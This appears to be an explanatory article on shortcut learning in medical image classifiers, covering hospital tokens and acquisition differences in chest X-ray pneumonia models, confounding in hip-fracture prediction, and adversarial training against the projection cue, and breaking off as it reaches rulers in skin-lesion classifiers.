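# Medical imaging shortcuts where the named artifact was only part of the cue

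## How a medical image classifier's shortcut gets its name, and how the name is tested

A medical image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image such as an X-ray or a photograph of a mole and returns a probability that the patient has a given disease. Developers train it on thousands of images with known labels ("pneumonia", "no pneumonia"), and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to use anything in the pixels that predicts the label, not only signs of disease. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists hospital-specific markers, differences in image resolution and demographic attributes as examples. Other papers use the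 terms spurious correlation, confounder or Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

A good score does not rule out a shortcut. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Developers mostly take their test images from the same collection as their training images, so a shortcut that works in one works in the other. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that the score then stays high during model selection and evaluation, and drops later on images where the shortcut is rarer or absent.

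When researchers find a shortcut, it becomes known by the feature the model is said to have used, such as the hospital's metal token, a ruler, or a chest drain. That feature is the *named cue*. The name doesn't establish whether the model relied on the cue entirely, mostly, or only a little.

### What a chest radiograph contains besides a chest

Most of the cases concern chest X-rays, which are made by passing a beam through the patient to a detector. Air lets most of the beam through, so healthy lung appears dark. Bone and metal stop it and appear white, while the heart, blood vessels and fluid appear grey. Pneumonia shows as a pale patch where the lung should be dark, and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) shows as a dark rim with no vessels in it.

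The picture also depends on the *projection*, the direction of the X-ray beam. A patient who can stand faces the detector, and the beam enters from the back (PA). For a patient too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bedside and the beam enters from the front (AP), which makes the heart look larger. So the projection carries some information about how sick the patient is.

Radiographs also carry lettering. The two sides of the body look much alike, and a few people have mirrored organs, so nobody can reliably tell left from right by anatomy alone. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* (2022) cites the case of a premature baby who died after staff, working from a radiograph with no side marked, drained the wrong side of the chest. Radiographs therefore need a *laterality marker*, a metal token or letter that shows left or right. *A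 clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* (Barry, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives the gold standard as placing a marker that blocks X-rays in the field before the exposure. Digital systems also let staff add a letter afterwards, so one department's marker can look quite unlike another's. Radiographs can carry other text too. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) tested software that strips annotations from radiographs and found nothing to strip in only 8.9% of them.

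Treatment devices such as pacemakers, tubes and drains also leave outlines in the image. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) note in *RoentMod* that these are often easier to spot than the disease. A drain in the chest usually means that a doctor has already made the diagnosis. *Acquisition differences* are less visible. These are differences between images that come from the scanner, settings, positioning, processing or file handling, and have nothing to do with the patient's disease.

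When a dataset pools images from several hospitals, artifacts that differ between the hospitals can predict the diagnosis, because the hospitals often have different rates of disease. For example, if two hospitals supplied equal numbers of radiographs, and 40% of the images from one showed pneumonia compared with 5% from the other, a model that recognised only the hospital would score an AUC of 0.75. In the extreme case, every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that many COVID-19 detectors had training data of this kind. In such data, any systematic difference between the sources, such as the marker's typeface, the width of the black border or the contrast, matches the label perfectly.

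### From a bright patch to a phrase

Researchers typically suspect a shortcut when a model does well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data but badly in an *external test*, which uses images from other hospitals. They may also suspect one when they notice that the model's errors have something in common. A researcher then computes a *saliency map*, a picture of which pixels most influenced one prediction, and lays it over the radiograph. If the bright patch sits on a metal token in the corner, for example, the researcher names the token as the shortcut.

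*ExSum* (2022) examines how people generalise from explanations of single predictions, using the example of a hospital's watermark on COVID-19 radiographs. People who conclude that a model relies on the watermark mean that it will do so in any image that has one, but their evidence is only a set of highlights on particular images.

Even for a single image, a saliency map shows where a network's attention falls but not what the network does with that part of the image, as *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out. A bright corner on the map could reflect a response to the token's shape, its brightness, or the black margin next to it. Maps also favour features that have a location. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that image contrast and sharpness can act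 as shortcuts. These are properties of the whole image, so a map cannot easily show them.

An experiment with a deliberately planted shortcut showed how misleading saliency maps can be. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto the hand radiographs of all the pre-puberty children in a bone-age dataset and trained a network on the result. To confirm that the network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had placed in other age classes, and counted a model as reliant only if more than 85% of these moved to "pre-puberty". They then compared the model's saliency maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity scale on which scores above 0.75 count as high and unrelated natural images score below 0.005. Four mapping methods scored between 0.65 and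 0.81. But the same methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on models that did not use the tag at all, so the maps highlighted the tag even when it had no role in the prediction. When the planted shortcut was a blurred background, the maps did not reliably reveal it.

The same team asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. Participants who did not know which shortcut to look for failed to reject the defective models conclusively, whichever explanation they saw. Among those who did know, only users of a method that scores concepts chosen in advance rejected the models. A saliency map can therefore support an existing suspicion about a visible object, though less strongly than it appears to, but it is a poor way to discover a shortcut that no one suspects yet.

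### Three questions inside one phrase

"The model reads the marker" combines three claims that need separate evidence: that the marker predicts the label in the data, that the trained model responds to it, and that it accounts for the model's score or decisions.

It is easiest to show that an artifact is present in the data. Researchers can count markers among sick and healthy patients, or train a second classifier to predict the source hospital from the image. These tests can show that the information is available, but not that the disease model uses it. Even finding the information inside the disease model doesn't show that. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained chest X-ray models to detect fluid around the lung and varied how much age information the models encoded. In one training set, patients with fluid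 were on average 11 years older than those without, and in another the ages matched. The team compared models from both sets that encoded age about equally well, meaning that a patient's age could be predicted from the models' internal features with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Models trained on the skewed set had a 47% disparity in performance per decade of age, compared with 1.6% for those trained on the matched set.

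The simplest measure of whether a model responds to a cue is the *subgroup gap*, the difference in performance between images with and without the cue. It requires no image editing, but the two groups of patients may differ in many other ways. Masking tests the cue more directly by covering it and checking whether the output changes, but the black rectangle is itself new to the model and may affect the output. A *swap test* partly addresses this by exchanging one region between two images and comparing the change in output with that from random swaps of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with laterality markers. A *counterfactual image* is a version of a real image, usually produced by a generative network, in which one stated thing, or the predicted class, is different. If the generator is free to change whatever flips the class, it can reveal cues that nobody had thought to name,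 including ones with no specific location, but the researcher must still check that the edit changed nothing else of importance.

None of these tests alone shows that the cue accounts for the behaviour. A rebalanced test set comes closer. The researcher selects images so that the cue is equally common among sick and healthy patients, then measures how much of the AUC remains. Retraining without the cue shows whether a model could do as well without it. External tests check many site-specific cues at once, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. If X-ray projection is correlated with disease at the new hospital too, the score there will also overstate how well the model detects disease.

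### An invented classifier with three cues

Suppose a COVID-19 classifier uses three shortcuts and no pathology: a style of laterality marker, a bright image border and high contrast. Its raw output is in *log odds*, the scale before conversion to a probability, on which adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The numbers are invented:

log odds = −3.5 + 3 × marker + 2 × border + 2 × contrast

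Each cue counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Cues in the image | Log odds | Probability of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, border and contrast | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Border and contrast | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Marker only | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| None | −3.5 | 0.03 |

Of the three cues, the marker has the largest effect. It multiplies the odds of a positive result by about 20, and a swap test would easily detect it. But at a threshold of 0.5, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive decision. The classifier still returns a positive when the marker is removed from an image with all three cues, and still returns a negative when the marker is added to an image with none. Removing the border and contrast together from an image with all three cues lowers the output from 0.97 to 0.38, which changes the decision to negative. The phrase "the model reads the marker" mentions neither the border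 nor the contrast.

The AUC doesn't show how strongly the model responds to the marker either. If every positive image has all three cues and every negative image has none, masking the marker everywhere leaves the positives with a score of 0.62 and the negatives with 0.03, so the ranking is still perfect. It also stays perfect if the marker is made equally common in both groups, because the lowest positive score is 0.62 and the highest negative score is 0.38. The AUC would therefore be 1.0 without the marker, even though the marker is in the data and the model responds to it strongly.

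### Editing the image and training again

If a new classifier is trained on the same images with the marker cropped out, border and contrast still separate the two groups. Training could well settle on a logit of −3.5 + 3.5 × border + 3.5 × contrast, which gives a probability of 0.97 with both cues and 0.03 with neither. Removing the marker made the old classifier much less confident, but the new one would lose no confidence and would still not detect disease.

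Editing a feature in the input shows how a trained model uses it. Retraining on images without the feature tests whether a model can learn the task from the remaining cues. When cues are redundant, the two tests can give different results, as Selby and colleagues found with classifiers that distinguish PA from AP radiographs. The classifier trained on the original radiographs lost accuracy when they removed the text from the test images, but those trained on images without text did well. The first model therefore relied on the text, although the task did not require it.

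Editing an image to test a cue can also lower a classifier's accuracy. In Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, a network's accuracy on everyday photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5% after the researchers replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information. Most of the drop therefore occurred because the edited images were unlike those the first network was trained on. Retraining can miss a cue, as the same paper acknowledges, because if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. The retrained network is also a different network from the one under investigation.

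A new model may even depend on features that the old one barely represented. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when two features predict the label equally well, networks mostly learn one of them, and sometimes hold less information about the other than an untrained network does. If the preferred feature is removed, the other becomes worth learning. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when developers try to suppress one shortcut among several. They composed pictures of cars in which the background and an object beside the car each matched the correct label 95% of the time, so both cues mismatched the label in only one training image in 400. Many of the standard remedies reduced reliance on one cue and increased it on the other.

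### Where a name falls short

The most common problem with these names is that they are incomplete, as "marker" was for the hypothetical classifier. If a hospital relies on that diagnosis and crops out its markers, its model will still use borders and contrast.

A name can also be too broad. "The marker" might mean its presence, shape, position or brightness, and each calls for a different edit. Li and colleagues found that classifiers of everyday photographs associated a watermark with the class "carton", because many training pictures of cartons had the name of a factory or a contact person printed across them. The effect persisted when they overlaid different words, so the presence of a watermark mattered, apparently regardless of its content. Naming the cue "the factory's name" would have led someone to remove the names without fixing the problem.

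The named artifact may instead only be correlated with the cue the classifier uses. Suppose one ward uses a particular metal token and also X-rays its sickest patients in bed. A subgroup gap between images with and without the token could then come entirely from the projection. In that case, masking the token would not change the output, and a swap test would do no better than random swaps.

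## 2018–2020: Hospital tokens, wards and scanners in pneumonia and hip-fracture models

The account of a pneumonia model that learned to recognize a hospital's metal token comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study tested how well a model would detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of its training images. Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked this for X-rays. They rebuilt the neural network from *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017). Rajpurkar and colleagues had trained it on images from a single source, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, and reported that it detected pneumonia better than the average radiologist.

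### Three hospital systems

The team collected 158,323 frontal chest radiographs: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network. According to labels drawn from radiologists' written reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

The authors give two reasons for such a large gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines at the bedsides of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling rule was also looser than the other two sites'. The software that read its reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network that recognised Mount Sinai images would therefore be predicting how the software labelled them as well as whether the patient had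 pneumonia.

The team trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. They made sure that no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and the test images, because a network can otherwise score well by memorising individual patients. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) suggests this memorising as one reason why models with accuracies above 99% are so often unusable in the clinic. The AUCs were as follows.

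| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Five of these results allow a comparison between a network's own hospitals and an outside one, and in three the outside score was significantly lower. The usually quoted drop is the joint network's, from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 at Indiana.

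The joint network scored 0.931 on the pooled patients from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, no better than the networks trained on one hospital each. After outside review, the authors added a comparison that explains the gap. A trivial model that ignored the image and gave each patient the average pneumonia rate of their hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled set.

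The AUC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't. By a rough count from the published rates, nearly three quarters of those pairs in the pooled set consist of a sick Mount Sinai patient and a healthy NIH patient, and the trivial model ranks all of them correctly. In almost all the remaining pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, so the model gives them the same score and earns half a point. That adds up to about 0.86, which explains the model's AUC of 0.861.

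Suppose the joint network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as it actually did (0.805 and 0.733). By the same counting, its pooled score would be about 0.93, which matches its actual score. Recognising the hospital and ranking patients moderately well within it would therefore be enough to produce the whole score, though a network could reach the same score in another way.

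The drop to 0.815 is therefore a poor measure of harm. The joint network did better at Indiana than either single-hospital network (0.756 and 0.725). Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the differences are well within the margin of error, but there is no sign here that pooling made the network worse at an outside hospital. The pooled test made the network look much better than it was. When the authors set each threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool might, the joint network wrongly flagged 29% of the healthy patients in the pooled set and 77% at Indiana.

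### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

None of this shows directly that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, because the hospitals differed in many ways. The team next varied how strongly the hospital was linked to the pneumonia label. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed. In the most unbalanced group, 990 Mount Sinai patients (9.9%) and 10 NIH patients (0.1%) had pneumonia.

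The preprint *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) describes training a new network on each group and testing it twice, on held-out patients with the same split and on the Indiana images. Each held-out set had about 3,900 images. The last column below is calculated here, not taken from the study, and shows the AUC a model would get on the held-out patients if it knew only the hospital.

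| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same split | AUC, Indiana | Hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The network did as well at Indiana as at its training hospitals when those hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. When the rates differed, it did better at the training hospitals and worse at Indiana, whichever training hospital had more pneumonia.

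The rise in scores at the home hospitals is better supported than the fall at Indiana, since each unequal group scored significantly higher at home than the equal one. The published tests compare each network's home score with its own Indiana score, and the Indiana scores have wide, overlapping intervals of 0.552 to 0.730 for the network with the most pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.645 to 0.819 for the one with equal rates. The groups also differed in a way the design did not intend. When nearly all the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai, the network learns what pneumonia looks like from bedside images with Mount Sinai's looser labels, which could explain some of the loss at outpatient Indiana.

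Still, this experiment is good evidence that a pneumonia network responds to the hospital when the hospital predicts the label, because it varies the suspected cause and tests the pneumonia network itself. It gives no information about which pixels the network uses to identify where an image comes from.

### The token and the rest of the image

After finishing the pneumonia results, the authors trained a different network to test whether the hospital system could be identified from the radiograph. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.59%).

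They then made heatmaps for 100 NIH images. The last layers of the network reduce a radiograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell (i, j) holds a list of numbers, X₁, X₂ and so on, and the network has a learned weight β for each number and each hospital h. The score of a hospital in one cell is

Yₕ(i, j) = β₀ₕ + Σₖ βₖₕ · Xₖ(i, j)

The network normally averages over all 49 cells before predicting the hospital. The team instead converted the three hospital scores in each cell into probabilities, as though that cell were the only evidence. On average, the probability for the NIH was at least 95% in 35.7 of the 49 cells, and the count ranged from 21 to all 49 across images. The corners contributed especially strongly.

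The well-known bright spot on the metal laterality marker, which a technician had placed in the corner of the X-ray field, appears in a second set of maps. To make these maps, the researchers took the NIH score in each cell, subtracted the other two hospitals' scores, and then subtracted the average over the whole image. They explain that the markers' contribution would otherwise not stand out among the many other cells that also indicated the NIH. They also note in the caption that the images highlight only the most influential regions. The bright spot therefore shows what remained after they removed the evidence common to the rest of the image.

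They concluded that the networks "did not require this indicator" and suggested that subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process or compress images could be enough. They also found that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in the network's internal features than pneumonia did.

### Two departments at Mount Sinai

The study also includes a second, rarely mentioned detection result. The team trained a network to tell whether Mount Sinai's portable radiographs came from inpatient wards or the emergency department. It classified every test image correctly, 5,805 from the wards and 449 from the emergency department.

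The authors didn't know why until they looked through the images by hand. The wards had used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department had used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so air appeared white. Those images also had distinctive lettering to mark the side of the body and the use of a portable machine. The difference would be obvious to anyone who saw a few of each side by side, but the researchers had been working with tens of thousands of images and had not compared them that way.

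An inverted greyscale changes every pixel, so cropping out the corners would have left this cue in place.

The network could identify the department perfectly, but at Mount Sinai this information was almost useless for ranking patients by their likelihood of pneumonia. Although the pneumonia rate was significantly higher on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), only 2,235 of the 31,076 portable images with a recorded department came from the emergency department. A model that knew only the department would score an AUC of about 0.51 on these images. The department could matter a great deal at a hospital where one scanner serves intensive care and another serves outpatients, which is the case the authors warn about.

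### How far the heatmaps can be trusted

The token maps and the count of 35.7 cells describe the network that identified hospitals. The pneumonia networks were separate, and information about the hospital helped them only as far as it predicted pneumonia. They may have used the same cues or different ones. No one in the study masked a token, swapped one between two images, or trained a pneumonia network on images without tokens. The claim that the pneumonia model read the token therefore combines an experiment on the pneumonia networks with maps from the hospital network.

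The 35 cells may also not correspond to 35 separate places that each reveal the hospital, which weakens the paper's broader interpretation of the count. Each cell sits over a 32 × 32 pixel square of a 224 × 224 image, but its values depend on a much larger area because each layer of the network combines neighbouring values from the layer before. The last block of the DenseNet-121 used here applies sixteen 3 × 3 filters in sequence, on a grid where one step equals 32 pixels of the original image. Each filter extends the view by one step on every side, so this block alone lets a cell draw on pixels up to 512 pixels away. Across all layers, the maximum field is 2,071 pixels wide, about nine times the width of the image.

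The pixels nearest a cell usually matter most, and the network also has shorter paths that skip layers, so the reach is smaller than that in practice. Still, a cell over the middle of a lung could in principle be responding to a token in the corner. Zech makes a milder point about his own maps in a 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, noting that the highlighted region can be wider than the feature that caused it.

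The authors' interpretation is probably still right. The department result shows that whole-image differences existed in the data, and Selby and colleagues, whose text-removal test was described earlier, found that a network can identify the projection without lettering. It would have been easy to test this directly by training the hospital network on squares of lung with no marker in them. If it still reached 99%, the field of view would no longer matter.

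Zech's blog post gives more direct evidence about the pneumonia model than the paper does. It shows heatmaps from a network trained on NIH images to detect disease, with each cell coloured by whether its probability of disease was above or below the dataset average. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the map was positive over the heart, but also over the word PORTABLE, the laterality marker and the edges of the image. For another, the area around the marker counted against the diagnosis. That scan was non-portable, and Zech guesses that it came from a setting with healthier patients.

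In one pneumonia example, the network gave a patient a 5% probability of pneumonia, high for this dataset (the 97.5th percentile), while assigning negative values to two of the most suspicious parts of the lung. The strongest positive contributions came from the lower edges of the frame. In a second patient, at the 88th percentile, the visible abnormality lowered the score, but the edges, the PORTABLE label and the markers kept it fairly high.

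Zech chose these few images, and saliency maps have the faults described earlier. The network was also trained on images from only one hospital, so the marker could indicate the type of scanner but not the hospital. Zech couldn't check the link with portable machines because the NIH data didn't record which images came from one. Even so, the best available maps of the disease model highlight the frame edges and the printed label as well as the marker, and in the most striking pneumonia example the edges contribute more than the marker.

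### How the finding became a token

The paper's figure made it easy to misreport the finding as one about a pneumonia detector. In the caption under the bright corner, the network "has learned to detect a metal token", which is correct, but that network was trained to identify the hospital.

Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in a paper on spurious correlations in radiology, write that an earlier system had "unexpectedly learned to identify metal tokens" in the training and test images, and that the tokens were obvious in hindsight. The description fits Zech and colleagues' study, or a summary of it. If that is the source, the description omits the pneumonia rates that made the hospital a useful cue, the image regions without a token that also identified the hospital, and Zech and colleagues' statement that the token wasn't needed. The word "obvious" also fits poorly, because although the token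 may have been easy to see, a team looking for this kind of problem missed the inverted greyscale.

Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, shorten it differently. They say that the network learned to identify the hospital of origin rather than the anatomical features of pneumonia. That keeps the main mechanism but goes too far on the second half, because the joint network still ranked patients within Mount Sinai at 0.805, where the hospital was the same for everyone. (Some of that 0.805 could of course come from other shortcuts, such as the type of scanner.)

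The hospital's own press release, *Artificial Intelligence May Fall Short When Analyzing Data Across Multiple Health Systems* (2018), doesn't mention the token. It says that the networks "cheated at their predictive task" by using the pneumonia rate at the training institution, and it lists scanner types and image resolution as possible factors. It also refers to CT scanners, although the study didn't use any.

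Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* covers a later study which found that lettering on radiographs can itself confuse networks. But nothing in Zech and colleagues' data suggests that covering the markers would have been enough to remove the shortcut.

### Hip fractures and a test set matched for everything

Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the hospital, but they did not estimate how much of its performance would remain without that information. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tried to estimate this for hip-fracture prediction, using images from a single hospital system.

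"Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables" (2019) used 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. About 3% of the radiographs showed a fracture. Each image came with records of five patient traits (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 features of the hospital's process, such as the department, the scanner, the technician, the radiation dose and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The researchers used Inception-v3, a network already trained on everyday photographs, to turn each radiograph into 2,048 numbers without retraining it. They compressed these to ten and fitted a simple statistical model to predict each variable.

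All 20 variables, including fracture, could be predicted from the image at better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for scanner model, 0.98 for manufacturer, 0.79 for the priority flag and 0.78 for fracture. The scanner was also the largest source of variation between the images. It was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers in the summary that the model received, so that summary largely described the scanner.

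Of these 19 variables, 15 were also significantly associated with fracture in the records. The hospital-process variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image alone. Adding the image to the process variables gave no improvement.

These results show only that the cues were available. To test whether the fracture model depended on them, the team rebuilt the test set. They matched each of its 207 fractures with a non-fracture image from a patient who was similar on a chosen list of variables, then repeated the matching with a longer list. They did not change the model.

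| Non-fracture images in the test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient traits | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient traits and hospital process | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which includes chance. The 2018 preprint reports that the model still flagged 153 of the 207 fractures, but it also flagged 128 of the 204 matched patients without a fracture.

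Matching on age and sex, as most researchers can do with public datasets, barely changed the result. If Badgeley and colleagues had stopped there, they would have concluded that the model was not confounded.

Of the work in this period, this study comes closest to showing that a set of cues accounts for a model's score. The authors conclude that the patient and process variables were the main source of the predictions, which seems fair for this model. But the result does not identify any one of them as the cause, and the table does not cleanly divide the fall in score into about 0.10 for patient traits and another 0.15 for the hospital process. The authors warn that matching on patients' symptoms also equalised the odds of fracture on the two busiest scanners, because staff send patients to different machines according to their symptoms. Part of the fall to 0.67 may therefore be due to the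 scanner.

The researchers also shrank each radiograph to 299 pixels a side, then reduced the network's features to ten numbers that captured 68% of their variation. They say they chose this set-up for speed because they wanted to compare many models, not build the best one. A hairline crack in the neck of the femur may be lost in this process, leaving the model little to use except the surroundings.

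Badgeley and colleagues applied the same matching to the test results of a second hip-fracture network, which Gale and colleagues had trained at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 before matching and stayed at 0.99 afterward. Badgeley and colleagues explain this by several differences between the two models. The Adelaide patients all came through emergency departments, and people had partly checked the labels by hand. Another network first located the hip joint and zoomed in, so the classifier received little besides the joint, at 1,024 pixels a side. Zooming in also removed the edges and corners, which hold much of the non-medical information. However, the Adelaide records listed fewer variables, so the matching was less strict, and the 0.99 is weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on shortcuts than it first appears.

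A confounded model could also lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice. A radiologist who sees a high fracture score may add to it what she already knows, that the patient is 85 and has just fallen, when the score already reflects both facts. The team simulated this with a formula that combines the image score and the patient's details as if they were independent. The formula scored 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The difference is small but significant, and its size in a real clinic would be unknown.

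### Training a pneumonia network to ignore the projection

Badgeley and colleagues changed only the test set. Janizek and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the COVID-19 study described earlier, instead tried to train a pneumonia network whose output didn't depend on one particular cue, the projection.

The training images came from CheXpert, a collection of Stanford radiographs, of which 191,229 were frontal. The external test used 249,995 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR, released by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The same software had labelled both collections from radiologists' reports, so differences in labelling, which complicate the Mount Sinai results, were less of a concern. Pneumonia should be more common in AP images, the usual bedside projection, but at Stanford 2.1% of the AP images carried the pneumonia label, compared with 3.9% of the PA images. A network that learned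 this pattern would apply a misleading association at most other hospitals.

Janizek and colleagues first showed that a network can tell AP from PA images perfectly (AUC 1.0) and men from women almost as well (0.9997). They then tested whether a second, small network could predict the projection or the patient's sex from the trained pneumonia network's output alone, which was one score per patient. It predicted the projection much better than chance, but sex no better than chance. Although sex was detectable in the radiographs, it didn't help predict the label, because pneumonia was about equally common in men and women at Stanford (2.39% and 2.42%). The test needs no image editing, but it can't distinguish a network that reads the projection directly from one that reads something correlated with it.

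They also repeated Zech and colleagues' experiment, varying pneumonia rates between projections instead of hospitals. They built four training sets of 20,000 Stanford images, with ratios of pneumonia rates between PA and AP of 1:1, 2:1, 10:1 and 100:1. As the ratio increased, the second network's AUC for predicting the projection from the pneumonia score rose from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.92 and 0.94. The pneumonia AUC on the MIMIC images fell from 0.65 to 0.62, 0.58 and 0.57.

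They then used a pixel-level saliency method, which avoids the coarse 7 × 7 grid, to see where the projection shows in the image. The laterality marker and the printed text mattered, but the important pixels were spread over the whole image, including the lungs. This makes sense, since the direction of the beam changes the apparent size of the organs. The map again comes from a network trained to identify the cue itself, and here the cue is the projection rather than the hospital. Still, it supports the suspicion that a marker is only the most visible part of a difference in how the images were acquired.

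To make the pneumonia score independent of the projection, they trained the two networks against each other. The second network tries to guess the projection v from the score s. The pneumonia network tries to predict the label y from the image x and at the same time to make the second network fail. It adjusts its weights to reduce

−log p(y | x) + log p(v | s)

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second grows as the guesses about the projection improve. Training alternates between the two networks until those guesses are no better than chance. The authors report reaching that point.

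They compared this adversarial training with ordinary training and three older remedies. The first gave the network the projection as an extra input. The second deleted 77,117 AP images so that both projections had the same pneumonia rate, and the third equalized the rates by sampling some images more often. The AUCs are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Stanford (internal) | MIMIC (external) |
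|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Projection as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting images | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Reweighting images | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversarial network scored highest on external images, 0.036 above ordinary training. This improvement is real but modest, given that the ordinary network's external score had a standard deviation of 0.016 between runs. The gap between the Stanford and external scores shrank from 0.088 to 0.008, but more than half of that came from a lower score at Stanford. That drop was expected, because the projection does help to predict the label within one hospital.

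Two of the older remedies lowered the external score. Deleting images removed 35% of the training data, which may explain part of that method's poor result. The adversarial method also didn't help when the team applied it to age, with an external AUC of 0.695 compared with 0.703 for ordinary training. The team had predicted this because they didn't expect the link between age and pneumonia to differ between hospitals. Pretraining on everyday photographs didn't cause the poor transfer either, since a network that started from random weights scored 0.783 at Stanford and only 0.599 on the MIMIC images.

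The adversarial network still encoded projection but had stopped using it to predict pneumonia. When Janizek and colleagues examined the last internal layer, AP and PA images fell into separate regions, but the direction separating them was now almost unrelated to the direction separating sick patients from healthy ones. If they had checked only whether projection was detectable inside the network, they would have concluded that the adversarial training had failed.

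The method works only on cues that somebody has thought of and recorded. MIMIC came without projection labels, so the authors couldn't measure how pneumonia and projection were related in the images where their network improved. The method also couldn't have been used on the inverted greyscale in Mount Sinai's emergency department images until someone had looked at the images and noticed it.

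## 2018–2023: Rulers and pen marks in skin-lesion classifiers

Skin-lesion classifiers take a photograph of a mole or other growth and estimate the chance that it is cancer, especially melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. Their best-known shortcut is the ruler. In the usual account, a classifier learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors are more likely to measure lesions that worry them.

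Writers generally trace the ruler story to Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), whose *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* is a three-page reply to two letters about automated diagnosis. Three of its authors had worked on a Stanford classifier whose 2017 paper claimed "dermatologist-level" performance. The reply is credited with a brief remark that the algorithm seemed more likely to call an image malignant if it contained a ruler, and that images with rulers were more often malignant in the training data. The reply's abstract doesn't mention rulers. The claim has circulated without numbers, such as the share of cancers photographed with a ruler or how much removing the ruler changes the score.

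Rulers were associated with malignancy in the data, and the classifier tended to label images with rulers as malignant. In many retellings, this becomes the much larger claim that the classifier detected rulers instead of cancer.

### Pen marks and scale bars on the same lesions

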